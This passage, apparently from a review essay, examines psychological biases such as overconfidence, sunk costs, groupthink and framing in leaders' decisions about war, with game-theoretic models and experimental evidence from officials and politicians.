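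People also overestimate how well others can read their intentions. When American-led forces advanced towards the Yalu River on China's border during the Korean War, Secretary of State Dean Acheson believed the Chinese could have "no possible shred of evidence" of a threat. China had already warned that it would intervene, and it did. Leaders who think their peaceful intentions are obvious will make little effort to reassure the other side and then read its alarm as aggression.

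Adversaries also tend to discount an offer because of who made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. Israeli Jews in one study rated a real Israeli peace plan less favourably when researchers told them it came from the Palestinians. A leader with this bias may reject terms they would have accepted from a mediator. But the author of a plan can be a clue to hidden drawbacks. Jervis similarly argues that during the Cold War, people who believed the Soviet Union was aggressive had good reason to distrust what it praised. Kahneman and Renshon accept that leaders should be wary and claim only that they are too wary. The experiment does not show how much authorship should matter.

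Their argument about optimism conflicts with Jervis's doubts about wishful thinking. They cite a survey in which 94 per cent of university professors rated themselves better teachers than the average at their institution. Owners of new small businesses typically gave themselves at least an 80 per cent chance of success, but only about a third of such businesses succeed. In their first bargaining example, the two sides' combined losses from war would equal 0.25 of the territory. If each side overestimated its chance of winning by 13 percentage points, no division would satisfy both. In Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War*, Renshon said that the planning for the Iraq war was excessively optimistic.

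Leaders may be worse placed than most people to correct such errors. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, points out that weather forecasters predict rain well because they make many forecasts and soon learn whether they were right. Leaders rarely face the same decision twice, and they can dismiss each failure as a special case.

The last of these biases affects decisions with more than one stage. In one experiment, people had a 25 per cent chance of reaching a second round, and had to choose beforehand between a sure $30 in that round and an 80 per cent chance of $45. Most (74 per cent) chose the $30. When researchers offered the same odds in one step, as a 25 per cent chance of $30 or a 20 per cent chance of $45, 58 per cent chose the $45. In the first version, people treated the $30 as certain and forgot that they might not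 reach the second round.

Kahneman and Renshon see the same error in Israel's debate over returning the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt in the 1970s. Hawks stressed how useful the Sinai would be in a war and neglected that giving it back could make war less likely. Suppose Israel had a 10 per cent chance of losing a war if it kept the Sinai and a 20 per cent chance if it did not. If returning the land cut the chance of war from 50 to 10 per cent, the overall risk of defeat would fall from 5 to 2 per cent. Decades of peace suggest that the hawks were wrong, but nobody in the 1970s knew the real probabilities. A hawk who thought Egypt would attack anyway could have opposed the deal without bias.

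### Sunk costs

A sunk cost is one that a leader has already paid and cannot recover, so it should not affect what the leader does next. Suppose a war has cost 50 so far, and spending another 50 would give a 47 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100. The expected prize is 47, less than the extra cost, so the leader should stop. But a leader who measures gains and losses from before the war sees stopping as a sure loss of 50. Fighting on offers a 47 per cent chance of breaking even and a 53 per cent chance of losing 100, which feels slightly better than the sure loss according to the value function.

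Kahneman and Renshon cite studies in which this tendency is stronger when groups decide, and when the person who made the original decision is still in charge. They also point out that an unbiased leader might keep fighting, because defeat may mean losing office or life, and losing a year later may be no worse. Fighting on can then be rational for the leader even if it ruins the country. A change of leader gives historians some help in distinguishing bias from self-interest, since a successor may have less to fear from admitting defeat.

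### Groupthink

Groupthink is the suppression of doubts to preserve agreement. The psychologist Irving Janis made the idea famous in his 1972 book *Victims of Groupthink*. He argued that it arises in close-knit groups under pressure, whose members also overrate the group's strength and morality and press dissenters to conform. Before the Bay of Pigs landing, Kennedy's adviser Arthur Schlesinger objected in private but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for it. If eight advisers each hide their doubts because they think the others approve, the president may mistake their agreement for eight independent judgements.

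Groupthink strengthens whichever policy the group already favours, so it can produce a reckless war or a complacent peace. Some of the conditions that contribute to it are common in crises. Renshon and Renshon (2008) note in *The Theory and Practice of Foreign Policy Decision Making* that fewer people tend to take part in decisions then, which speeds up the response but leaves fewer people to object.

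Critics have attacked Janis's theory partly because he knew how his cases had ended before he looked for symptoms in them. In a 1992 study of the same kinds of cases, Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that a group's closeness did little to predict the symptoms, but faults in its procedures did predict them. Roderick Kramer argued in 1998 that Kennedy approved the Bay of Pigs plan partly because cancelling it would have hurt him politically, a calculation that can be explained without group pressure. Advisers may also stay silent out of fear, even if they feel no loyalty to the group. McDermott describes autocrats whose subordinates fear for their jobs or lives if they disagree.

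Jervis recommends appointing people to argue for unpopular interpretations. He thinks they will argue better if they believe what they say, so a leader has to recruit real opponents of the policy. This counters groupthink, but it will not help if the opponents expect to be punished for dissenting.

### Anger, fear, humiliation and status

Crises also put leaders under stress. Renshon and Renshon describe an experiment in which people who expected an electric shock tended to answer before considering all the options. In another, two groups had equal time for a task, but the group told to hurry came up with fewer alternatives. In one study of leaders' crisis statements, the Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko was the only one whose reasoning became more complex, though Richard Nixon claimed that crises bring out a leader's hidden strengths, and some scholars agree.

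In experiments, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that angry people see less risk and take more risks, while frightened people do the opposite. In the first example in this article, a leader should fight only if the chance of victory is above 60 per cent. If the evidence supports an estimate of 50 per cent, anger might raise the leader's estimate to 65 and lead to war, while fear might lower it to 40.

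But fear can also lead to war if the leader is more afraid of waiting than of fighting. In the preventive-war example, A keeps the peace if it expects its chance of winning to fall from 80 to 60 per cent, but attacks if fear makes it expect a fall to 50 per cent.

Joslyn Barnhart argues in *The Consequences of Humiliation* (2020) that states often respond to a humiliating defeat by using force against weaker countries that had no part in it, to show that they are still great powers. Concern about status, a state's rank in the eyes of others, may also contribute to conflict before any defeat. In *Fighting for Status* (2017), Jonathan Renshon links conflict to leaders' belief that their state receives less recognition than it deserves.

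Status, like glory, can be a goal rather than an error, and other governments may defer to a state that has it. But status is hard to share, because one state can rise in rank only if another falls. Two leaders who could easily divide a piece of land may refuse if each sees the compromise as a public loss of rank.

### Can a bias be useful?

The political scientist Dominic Johnson argues in *Strategic Instincts* (2020) that some biases help the people who have them. Evolution favours habits that aid survival, even when they produce false beliefs. If treating a peaceful rival as hostile does 10 units of harm, and treating a hostile rival as peaceful does 200, a leader should prepare for hostility whenever its probability is above about 5 per cent. Someone who always assumed the worst would usually be wrong, but would suffer less harm over time than someone who trusted every rival that was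 probably peaceful.

Overconfidence may also help a leader keep trying when a realist would give up, as in Johnson's example of George Washington in the American War of Independence. It may solve part of the bluffing problem that Fearon described, because leaders who overrate their strength can seem more convincing than leaders who know they are lying.

But a leader can be cautious without holding false beliefs. In the example, someone who correctly estimated a 10 per cent chance of hostility would also prepare for it. A bias towards suspicion is useful only if people are bad at such calculations or have no time for them. The harm it does also depends on how the rival responds. If preparations frighten the rival into an arms race and the harm from a false alarm rises to 100, the threshold for preparing rises from about 5 to 33 per cent. Jervis weighed the same two risks in 1968 and accepted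 that leaders might not be better off if they corrected their suspicion.

An instinct may also no longer suit the decisions leaders face. Renshon and Renshon accept that most mental shortcuts serve people well, but warn that errors in politics do far more harm than they did in the evolutionary past. Overconfidence might once have led two rivals to fight over food. Even if that bias usually helped then, a single mistake it causes between nuclear powers could be disastrous.

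### Explaining everything afterwards

With a long enough list of biases, a historian can explain any decision. The historian can attribute an attack to optimism, inaction to attachment to the status quo, and fighting on after defeats to sunk costs. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases*, complains that Kahneman and Renshon never ask in their chapter whether each bias could also make leaders too dovish.

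Several of these biases could also make leaders less willing to fight. Optimists may expect too much from negotiations, as Kahneman and Renshon admit. Loss aversion can also prevent wars. Suppose a leader who is content with the status quo could gain 100 by winning a war or lose 100 by being defeated. An unbiased leader would fight if the chance of winning were above 50 per cent. A leader who weighed gains and losses according to the value function would need a chance above 69 per cent. The claim that biases favour hawks therefore depends partly on which situations one looks at. Caplan adds that Kahneman and Renshon's chapter omits a plausible hawkish bias, since "Let's stand up for our country" sounds better than "Maybe we'll lose".

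Kahneman and Renshon claim less than their critics sometimes suggest. They say they found no deep reason for the hawkish pattern, that it may have exceptions, and that psychology cannot supply a theory of war. They also warn of hindsight bias, which makes past errors look more obvious than they were. They want historians to treat each bias as a hypothesis and check it against evidence of what leaders believed, wanted or feared at the time. Before blaming a long war on sunk costs, for instance, a historian should look for records of the leader judging peace terms by what the war had already cost. If the records show that the leader weighed only future costs and gains, that explanation fails.

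## How can bias be written into a game-theoretic model?

A leader in Fearon's bargaining model can be biased, although scholars often treat biases and bargaining problems as rival explanations of war. The simplest way to add a bias is to change the leader's estimate of the chance of winning.

### Adding overconfidence

In the first bargaining example, A had a 60 per cent chance of winning a territory worth 1, and war would cost A 0.1 and B 0.15. Now suppose A overrates its chance of winning by e, and B overrates its own by f. A will refuse any share below p + e − a, and B will refuse any share below 1 − p + f − b. These minimum shares add up to more than the whole territory, so that no settlement satisfies both, when

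e + f > a + b.

The right side is the total cost of the war, here 0.25. If each side overestimates its chance of winning by 0.10, A insists on at least 0.60 and B on at least 0.35. These demands add up to 0.95 of what is in dispute, so the two sides can still agree. If each overestimates its chance by 0.15, A insists on at least 0.65 and B on at least 0.40, which add up to 1.05, so no division satisfies both.

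Only the sum of the errors, e + f, matters. One leader's error of 0.30 has the same effect as two errors of 0.15, and pessimism on one side can cancel optimism on the other. The sum cannot exceed 1, which it reaches when both sides are certain they will win. So if war would cost the two sides more than the territory is worth, as a nuclear war would, some settlement will still look better to both than fighting, unless they also underestimate the costs.

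Smaller errors can still cause wars. Suppose A overrates its chance of winning by 0.10 and B makes no error, so any share for A between 0.60 and 0.75 would keep the peace. If B knows how confident A is, it will offer 0.60, and A will profit from its mistake. If B doesn't know and offers only 0.55, A will fight.

### Would rational leaders stay optimistic?

The condition above treats each side's estimate as fixed. But a government that sees its enemy preparing to fight learns something about how strong the enemy thinks itself, and perhaps should become less confident.

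*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) illustrates this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. They then say at the same time whether they want to play. If both agree, the higher number gains 1, the lower number loses 1, and each player pays a small fee. If either refuses, nobody gains or loses.

If Alice thinks only about her own die, she will play with a 4, 5 or 6. But if Bob reasons the same way, he will agree only when he has at least a 4. Alice can then at best tie with a 4, and with a 5 she is as likely to lose as to win, so she should play only with a 6. Bob should do the same. If both play only with a 6, they can only tie and pay the fee, so neither should ever play.

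Fey and Ramsay prove a similar result for war. They assume that both sides held the same beliefs before either received secret intelligence, and that war starts only if both choose it. Either side can instead choose a settlement, whose terms don't depend on who asked for it. For rational leaders to fight in some situations, each side would have to expect more from war than from settling, on average across those situations. But the two sides' real chances of winning add up to 1, as do their shares of a settlement, and war also causes losses. They can't both do better by fighting, and rational leaders know this. If both knew war was coming and they had a hotline, at least one would want to call with an offer the other would accept.

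The result holds under some kinds of bias and, with a further technical condition, even for leaders who ignore bad news. It fails for leaders so deluded that they rule out the true situation, for example by treating a hopeless war as one they are sure to win.

Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that this model lets one side impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and would lose 0.25 by fighting, so war is worth 0.25 to each. If the settlement gives one side 0.8 and the other 0.2, the second side would do better by fighting. In Fey and Ramsay's model it can't, because the first side can choose the settlement and keep its 0.8. In a real crisis, the first side would have to offer more to avoid war.

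Slantchev and Tarar prefer a model like the earlier example of the bold demand, in which a refusal means war. In its simplest version, war occurs only when the side making the demand is confident that its opponent is weak but the opponent is in fact strong, so both sides are optimistic. Slantchev and Tarar also argue that threats reveal less than an agreement to play dice, because a weak government may bluff, while nobody with a low number wants to play.

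Fey and Ramsay had anticipated part of this reply. They argued that once the opponent refuses, the first side knows it faces a strong enemy and would like to make a better offer, but the model's rules don't allow one. Slantchev and Tarar answer that the first side can know this only if the opponent must be either weak or strong. Suppose the opponent's chance of winning could be 25, 50 or 75 per cent, and the first side considers these 47, 33 and 20 per cent likely. If each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, the best first offer is 0.15, which only the weakest opponent would accept. After a refusal, the first side should think the strongest opponent about 38 per cent likely. It would still be optimistic enough to risk war, because its best second offer would be 0.4, which the strongest opponent would also refuse.

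Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, showed that when either side can start a war alone, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, defended the mutual optimism explanation on other grounds. A state may attack because it cares a great deal about the dispute, even if it expects to lose. Its enemy therefore can't tell whether it is eager to fight because it has good intelligence or because it cares so much.

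Both camps accept that secrets can lead rational states to war. They disagree about whether optimism on both sides is the cause, and that depends largely on whether a government can stop a war just by asking to negotiate. It usually can't, so Slantchev and Tarar's model of a crisis is more realistic. But the dice game still helps identify a biased leader. An enemy's readiness to fight should make a leader at least a little less confident, unless there is good reason to think the enemy is bluffing or unusually resolved.

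### Leaders who make random mistakes

Most game-theoretic models assume that players always choose their best option. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, assumed instead that players choose better options more often, but not always, and expect others to do the same. In the most common version of this quantal response equilibrium, a player with two options chooses the first with probability

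exp(λu₁) / [exp(λu₁) + exp(λu₂)].

Here u₁ and u₂ are the expected utilities of the options, exp(x) is 2.718 raised to the power x, and λ measures the player's precision. Suppose the options are worth 2 and 1. A player with a precision of 0 chooses at random, so picks the better option 50 per cent of the time. This rises to 73 per cent with a precision of 1 and 95 per cent with a precision of 3.

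In a crisis, each side has to allow for the other's mistakes. Suppose A can threaten B or leave it alone, and leaving it alone is worth 2.5 to A. If A threatens, B can yield, which is worth 2 to B, or fight, which is worth 1. A gets 4 if B yields and loses 40 if B fights. If neither side made mistakes, A would threaten and B would yield.

With a precision of 3, B fights about 5 per cent of the time, which cuts the value of a threat to 1.9. A now does better to leave B alone, but with the same precision it threatens by mistake about 15 per cent of the time, so the chance of war is about 0.7 per cent. If A failed to expect B's mistakes and assumed that B would always yield, it would threaten 99 per cent of the time, raising the chance of war to almost 5 per cent. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) sets out the general method for games like this, in which players move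 in turn.

The mistakes in these models are random, so they are not biases. To model an overconfident leader, a researcher has to put the leader's inflated estimate of the chance of winning into the expected utilities before applying the formula. The approach can also be too flexible. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that even with strong restrictions on the errors, the approach can fit any pattern of behaviour in a game where players choose simultaneously. Researchers need to add assumptions, such as the exact formula above, before evidence can count against it.

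### Leaders who think only a few steps ahead

Quantal response players make mistakes, but they correctly predict how often others will make them. Level-k models drop the assumption that players predict each other correctly. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on.

In the dice game, suppose a level-0 player agrees to play whatever they roll. A level-1 player expects this, so they learn nothing from a rival's agreement and agree with a 4, 5 or 6. A level-2 player agrees only with a 6, and a level-3 player never agrees. Two level-1 players will both agree in a quarter of games, and two level-2 players in one game in 36.

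Level-1 players can therefore go to war through mutual optimism even though each reads their own die correctly. Fey and Ramsay's proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that leaders understand each other's strategies, even when they ignore other information. Thinking further ahead helps only if the rival does too. A level-3 player refuses to play even with a 6, which is a serious mistake against a level-1 rival.

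There is good evidence that people depart from equilibrium in simple games. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) notes that even professional game theorists do, and recommends a model that combines random errors with a limited number of steps of reasoning. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) also tests versions in which the amount of error and the number of steps vary from game to game. If they do, estimates from a laboratory game may be a poor guide to how a cabinet reasons in a crisis.

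### Leaders who gain more from war than their country

A leader can also start a ruinous war without making any mistake. *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) defines a leader's "political bias" as their share of the gains from war divided by their share of the losses. The term describes an unusual incentive rather than an error of judgement. A leader with a political bias of 3 may know the odds exactly, but their share of the gains is three times their share of the losses.

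In Jackson and Morelli's example, two countries each have a wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each country 10, and the winner also takes 40 from the loser. A country that attacks can expect to gain 0.5 × 40 = 20 and lose 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 30, so war is a bad choice for the country. But its leader multiplies the gains by their political bias, so they will want war if that bias is above 1.5.

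Whether war follows also depends on the other leader. If both leaders have a political bias of 1, neither wants to fight. If one has a bias of 3 and the other a bias of 1, the second will pay the first 10 to keep the peace, and would pay no more. If both have a bias of 3, each prefers war and no payment can prevent it.

Two leaders with a political bias of 1 never fight if they can make payments and enforce a peace agreement. Jackson and Morelli offer this as a reason why democracies rarely fight each other, assuming that democratic leaders' interests are closer to the public's. A leader who fears losing office after a defeat may have a political bias below 1, and so be more reluctant to fight than the public would like.

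The example also shows why citizens might choose an aggressive leader. A country whose leader has a political bias of 3 can collect 10 from a neighbour whose leader is unbiased. But if victory turns out to be worth 60 instead of the expected 40, the same leader will demand more than the neighbour is willing to pay. The countries will then fight, even though the citizens took a reasonable gamble and the leader acted rationally.

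A leader's taste for risk similarly narrows the bargaining range or eliminates it, according to *Applications*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on psychology and war. Suppose A's leader in the first bargaining example values a share x of the territory at x². War is still worth 0.5 to A, but the leader now needs a share of about 0.71 to match it, so the bargaining range shrinks from 0.5–0.75 to about 0.71–0.75.

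### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose B offers A 0.55 of the territory in the first bargaining example, and A refuses and attacks. With a 60 per cent chance of winning, a leader who judged the odds correctly and cared about the country's full costs would have accepted anything above 0.50. Perhaps A has a secret weapon that raises its real chance to 70 per cent. Perhaps its leader wrongly believes the chance is 70 per cent. Or perhaps the leader knows it is 60 per cent but will personally bear none of the costs. In all three cases A refuses anything below 0.60, so observers can't infer the reason from the refusal alone. Economists call this an identification problem.

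The causes can also combine. Suppose war would cost the two sides 0.25 in total, A overrates its chance of winning by 0.15, and B's leader bears none of B's cost of 0.15. Either problem alone would leave room for a deal. Together they add up to 0.30, which is more than the total cost of war, so no deal is possible. A historian who blamed the war only on overconfidence, or only on selfishness, would be wrong.

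Fey and Ramsay prove that for any model in which leaders start with the same beliefs but misread the evidence, there is another in which they read the evidence perfectly but start with different beliefs, and both predict the same behaviour. Researchers therefore cannot tell these two explanations apart from leaders' choices alone.

Private estimates from before the war are much stronger evidence than public predictions of victory. If A's leader privately put the chance of victory at 60 per cent, overconfidence about winning did not cause the attack. If the estimate was 70 per cent, a historian can check whether it rested on a real secret. Debs points out that leaders who fight for other reasons still have cause to predict victory publicly, because sounding confident protects their honour and motivates their troops.

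Historians can also look for secrets that later came to light. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, Bas and Schub studied secret alliances, which can lead a country to underrate its enemy. They argue that Austria-Hungary and Serbia had different expectations about German involvement in the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09, which made the crisis worse. A government that underrates its enemy because it could not have known about an ally is mistaken but not biased.

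Another test is how leaders respond to facts that both sides can see. Suppose a battle shows everyone that A's chance of winning is only 50 per cent. A leader who had only lacked information should now accept anything above 0.40. An overconfident leader will lower their estimate too little. A leader who bears none of the costs will lower the estimate correctly but still insist on 0.50. Historians can also detect this last kind of leader by checking whether leaders become more cautious when they have more to lose personally.

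Hafner-Burton, Haggard and colleagues (2017), in *The Behavioral Revolution and International Relations*, make this kind of comparison for the Iraq War, arguing that the Clinton and Bush administrations had similar information about Iraq but very different beliefs. If so, new information doesn't explain why only the Bush administration invaded. Different goals or different starting beliefs could still explain it without bias.

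Even if researchers know that a leader privately put the chance of winning at 70 per cent, the outcome of one war can't show that the estimate was too high. They need many estimates from people like those who advise leaders, or experiments in which everyone has the same information and no one stands to gain personally from war.

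## Do officials show these biases when they are tested?

For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 probability estimates from 1,894 national security officials, the largest public set of its kind. The officials came from more than forty NATO allies and partners and were studying at four military education programmes, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. Almost three-quarters were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. In most classes more than 90 per cent took part, which limits self-selection.

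Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true. Most were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Some were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

### How often were they right?

Officials are well calibrated if the statements they give a 70 per cent chance of being true prove true about 70 per cent of the time. The officials Friedman tested were poorly calibrated. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance were true only 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. Even when they expressed complete certainty, by answering 0 or 100 per cent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

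Friedman also gave each official a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. An official who gives 90 per cent to a true statement scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, and one who gives 90 per cent to a false statement scores (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81. Since 57 per cent of the statements at this level were true, the average score on them was

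0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81 = 0.354.

Someone who answered 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25, and someone who answered 57 per cent every time would have scored 0.245. The officials' knowledge about these statements therefore did very little to improve their scores, while their excess certainty made their scores much worse.

The average score over the whole survey was 0.280. Sixty-eight per cent of the officials did worse than if they had answered 50 per cent to everything, and 16 per cent did worse than they could expect from picking probabilities at random. They did know something, because the statements they thought likely were true more often than those they thought unlikely. But 96 per cent of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

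Their profession did little to prevent overconfidence. Friedman gave one class's survey to 775 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and they were about as overconfident as the officials. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, did much better. When they gave an event a 95 per cent chance, it happened about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for the officials. However, the volunteers answered different questions, which may explain some of the gap.

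Friedman thinks these results cast doubt on the realist assumption that officials judge uncertainty rationally because they have strong incentives to do so. Mearsheimer and Rosato could answer that they define rationality by credible theories and open debate, so percentage estimates can't show whether officials meet their standard. The results are more damaging to the claim that expected utility describes how officials think, since calculating expected utility requires probabilities.

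### Overconfidence is not the same as optimism

Friedman measured whether people are too certain, which is different from whether they overrate their own side. A leader who is 90 per cent sure of victory when the evidence supports 57 per cent overrates the chance by 0.33. In the earlier bargaining example, where the two sides' losses from war total 0.25, that error alone would rule out a settlement. But a leader who gives victory a 10 per cent chance when the evidence supports 32 per cent is also too certain, and so is too reluctant to fight. Excess certainty therefore makes war more likely only if leaders already tend to expect victory.

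A second pattern makes such a lean more likely. When officials put the chances at 90 per cent, they were off by 33 percentage points, compared with 22 when they put them at 10 per cent. They seemed to find it easier to believe a false statement than to doubt a true one. To check that his wording had not caused this, Friedman wrote 280 questions in two opposite versions and gave each official one version at random. For example, half were asked for the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and half for the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100 per cent. Across all the questions, the totals averaged 110 per cent, and 244 of the 280 were above 100.

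Friedman suggests that people can more easily imagine how a statement might be true than how it might be false, or that they tend to agree with what is put to them. Either tendency could contribute to mutual optimism, because each government's staff ask whether their own army will win, and so the two sides judge opposite statements. If their estimates added up to 110 per cent, the combined error would be 0.10. This is less than the cost of war in the bargaining example, so on its own it would prevent a deal only if war cost less than that. The error could be larger in a real dispute, where officials also have hopes and loyalties, but Friedman's questions did not test this.

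He advises officials to divide probability among several possibilities instead of judging one at a time. An official who must divide 100 per cent between victory, defeat and stalemate cannot give all three a high probability.

### Two minutes of training

Before some of the surveys, Friedman showed a random half of the officials a short text with a graph of earlier groups' results. It explained that those groups had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better with less certainty. Officials spent an average of two minutes on it. Those who read the text had an average Brier score of 0.274, against 0.291 for those who did not (lower is better), and nearly all of the improvement came from giving more cautious answers.

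This is a large improvement for two minutes of training, though the trained officials still did worse than someone who answered 50 per cent to every question. They also took the test straight after reading the text, which came close to explaining how to improve their score. Friedman could survey each person only once, so he does not know whether the lesson lasted, and he calls for repeated tests. Other experiments used longer courses. Megan Kelly and David Mandel found that six instructional videos made intelligence analysts' judgements more accurate, and an hour of online training helped forecasters in the Good Judgment Project.

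### Forecasts made on the job

Studies of real intelligence work have had more mixed results. Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from the Middle East division of Canada's Intelligence Secretariat and found the analysts underconfident, meaning their forecasts were right more often than the stated probabilities implied. Nicholas Miller studied 199 judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons in US National Intelligence Estimates, the intelligence agencies' joint assessments. The early judgements were quite overconfident, but later ones were better. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found that 99 forecasts by US analysts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

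Friedman, who reviews all three studies, attributes their disagreement to small samples from narrow groups. That is a reasonable explanation for the 99 forecasts but a weaker one for the Canadian study, which is small compared with his own but large enough to show a consistent pattern. The tasks also differed. The Canadian analysts were writing as part of their job about the region they worked on, while Friedman's officials answered quickly on many subjects and were told not to look anything up. Some scholars also think that intelligence agencies discourage analysts from taking risks with their judgements, which would make written forecasts more cautious.

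Friedman tested whether the difference arose because officials judge the future better than they judge facts, or because they express themselves better in words than in numbers, and found that neither was true. On about 2,500 forecasts, the officials were even more overconfident than on current facts, though Friedman could not make the two sets of questions equally hard. When officials used phrases such as "likely" instead of percentages, the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 per cent of the time, while those they said had a "remote chance" were true only 12 per cent of the time, so they also leaned towards belief when they answered in words.

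A quiz can also make people look overconfident if its author picks surprising facts. Friedman used more than 250 questions and found similar results in virtually every subset, so a few trick questions cannot explain the overconfidence. But most participants did not know the answers to most questions, and the questions overall may have been harder than the judgements participants make in their own field.

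### Politicians and the wording of a choice

Leaders also have to choose between options, as well as judge probabilities. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) tested how politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel choose between policies, and gave the same problems to citizens of those countries. In Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (2018), two of the researchers describe how they met several hundred lawmakers for hour-long interviews and gave them the experiments on a tablet or laptop.

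One experiment used the "Asian disease" problem, a standard test of framing. In its usual form, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. Some participants read that one programme would save 200 people for certain, while the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Others read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first. The expected number of survivors is 200 under both programmes, and an official unaffected by framing would choose the same programme under either wording.

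The study's appendix, *Supporting Materials for "Non-Representative Representatives"*, gives the results for 154 politicians and 1,557 citizens. Among politicians, 41 per cent chose the gamble when the problem was worded in terms of lives saved and 80 per cent when it was worded in terms of deaths, a difference of about 39 percentage points. Among citizens, the share rose from 36 to 71 per cent, or about 35 points. Politicians were somewhat more willing to gamble under both wordings. Only 29 of the politicians were Israeli, too few to compare that country with the others. *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives* (Sheffer and Loewen, 2018) reports that wording also changed the stated risk preferences of 440 local politicians in the United States who were given a modified version of the problem.

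This is good evidence that elected office does not remove framing effects. In a real crisis, however, officials are not limited to one description of a policy. A minister can hear from one adviser how many people it would save and from another how many it would leave to die, and may notice that the two descriptions are equivalent.

### Sunk costs and the fear of losing status

In a second experiment, 382 politicians read about a government programme that had lent $500 million to small businesses and was meant to recover all of it. It was short by either $50 million or $200 million. The department in charge wanted another $100 million, which it projected would recover both the shortfall and the new money. Among the politicians, 84 per cent voted to continue, compared with 71 per cent of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues conclude that politicians are more prone to the sunk-cost fallacy than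 the public.

The task does not fully support that conclusion. If the department is right, spending $100 million returns $150 million in one version and $300 million in the other, so a politician who considered only future returns would also vote yes. Politicians may have agreed more often than citizens because they trust government departments more. If reluctance to write off sunk costs explained their votes, support should have been higher after a loss of $200 million than after a loss of $50 million. It was 81 per cent after the larger loss and 86 per cent after the smaller one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

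The researchers also told some participants that an election was a month away and that reporters wanted to know how they would vote. Support was 81 per cent among politicians told this and 86 per cent among the others, again a difference that could be due to chance. Expecting to answer to the public did not make politicians noticeably more careful, though hypothetical reporters put less pressure on them than real ones would. In other tasks, politicians favoured whichever policy the researchers labelled the status quo more strongly than citizens did, and were no more patient about waiting for benefits.

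Jonathan Renshon's *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015) reports an experiment on political and military leaders. Fear of losing status made people more likely to keep putting money into a failing investment, but feeling powerful reduced this effect. The result suggests that sunk costs matter most when giving up would be humiliating, so a leader who can withdraw quietly may find it easier to stop. It also fits the earlier point that the people who made a decision find it hardest to reverse, since they have the most status to lose.

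### Does experience make better bargainers?

Fearon's theory of war assumes that leaders will accept any settlement better for them than fighting. The ultimatum game tests a similar assumption in the laboratory. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing, so anyone who cares only about money should accept even a very small share. Students and members of the public often refuse low offers, but many scholars expected experienced negotiators to be more willing to accept them.

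In *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining* (2014), Brad LeVeck and colleagues had 102 policy and business elites, with an average of 21 years' experience, play the game. The elites were more likely than students or the public to refuse low offers, and the most experienced tended to demand even more.

Such refusals could eliminate a wide bargaining range. When state A had an 80 per cent chance of winning, it needed at least 0.7 of the territory, and B should have accepted anything above 0.05. If B's leaders refused any share below 0.4 because they found it insulting, the two demands would add up to 1.1 and no division would satisfy both sides. Their refusal need not be a mistake. They may value fairness for its own sake, or they may have learned over long careers that negotiators who accept poor offers receive more of them. Refusing poor offers to discourage more of them makes sense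 in diplomacy, where the same states meet repeatedly, but it loses money in a game that ends after one offer.

In *The Cognitive Revolution and the Political Psychology of Elite Decision Making*, Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor (2013) reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that highly experienced elites are more likely to decide as rational models describe and are better at strategic bargaining. They also found that these elites are more prone to overconfidence. Friedman's data only partly support that last finding, since the officials he surveyed were about as overconfident as the public on the same survey.

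Their two conclusions are compatible, because bargaining and estimating probabilities are different skills. A negotiator who asks for too much soon sees the other side walk out, but officials seldom get such clear feedback on their probability estimates. To show that experience matters outside the laboratory, Hafner-Burton and colleagues examined the crisis between the United States and North Korea. They argue that the large shift in US signals between 2002 and 2006 is better explained by changes in how experienced the American decision-makers were than by weariness with the Iraq War or other rival explanations. With only one crisis, it is hard to separate the effect of the officials' experience from everything else that changed in those four years.

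### Can ordinary people stand in for leaders?

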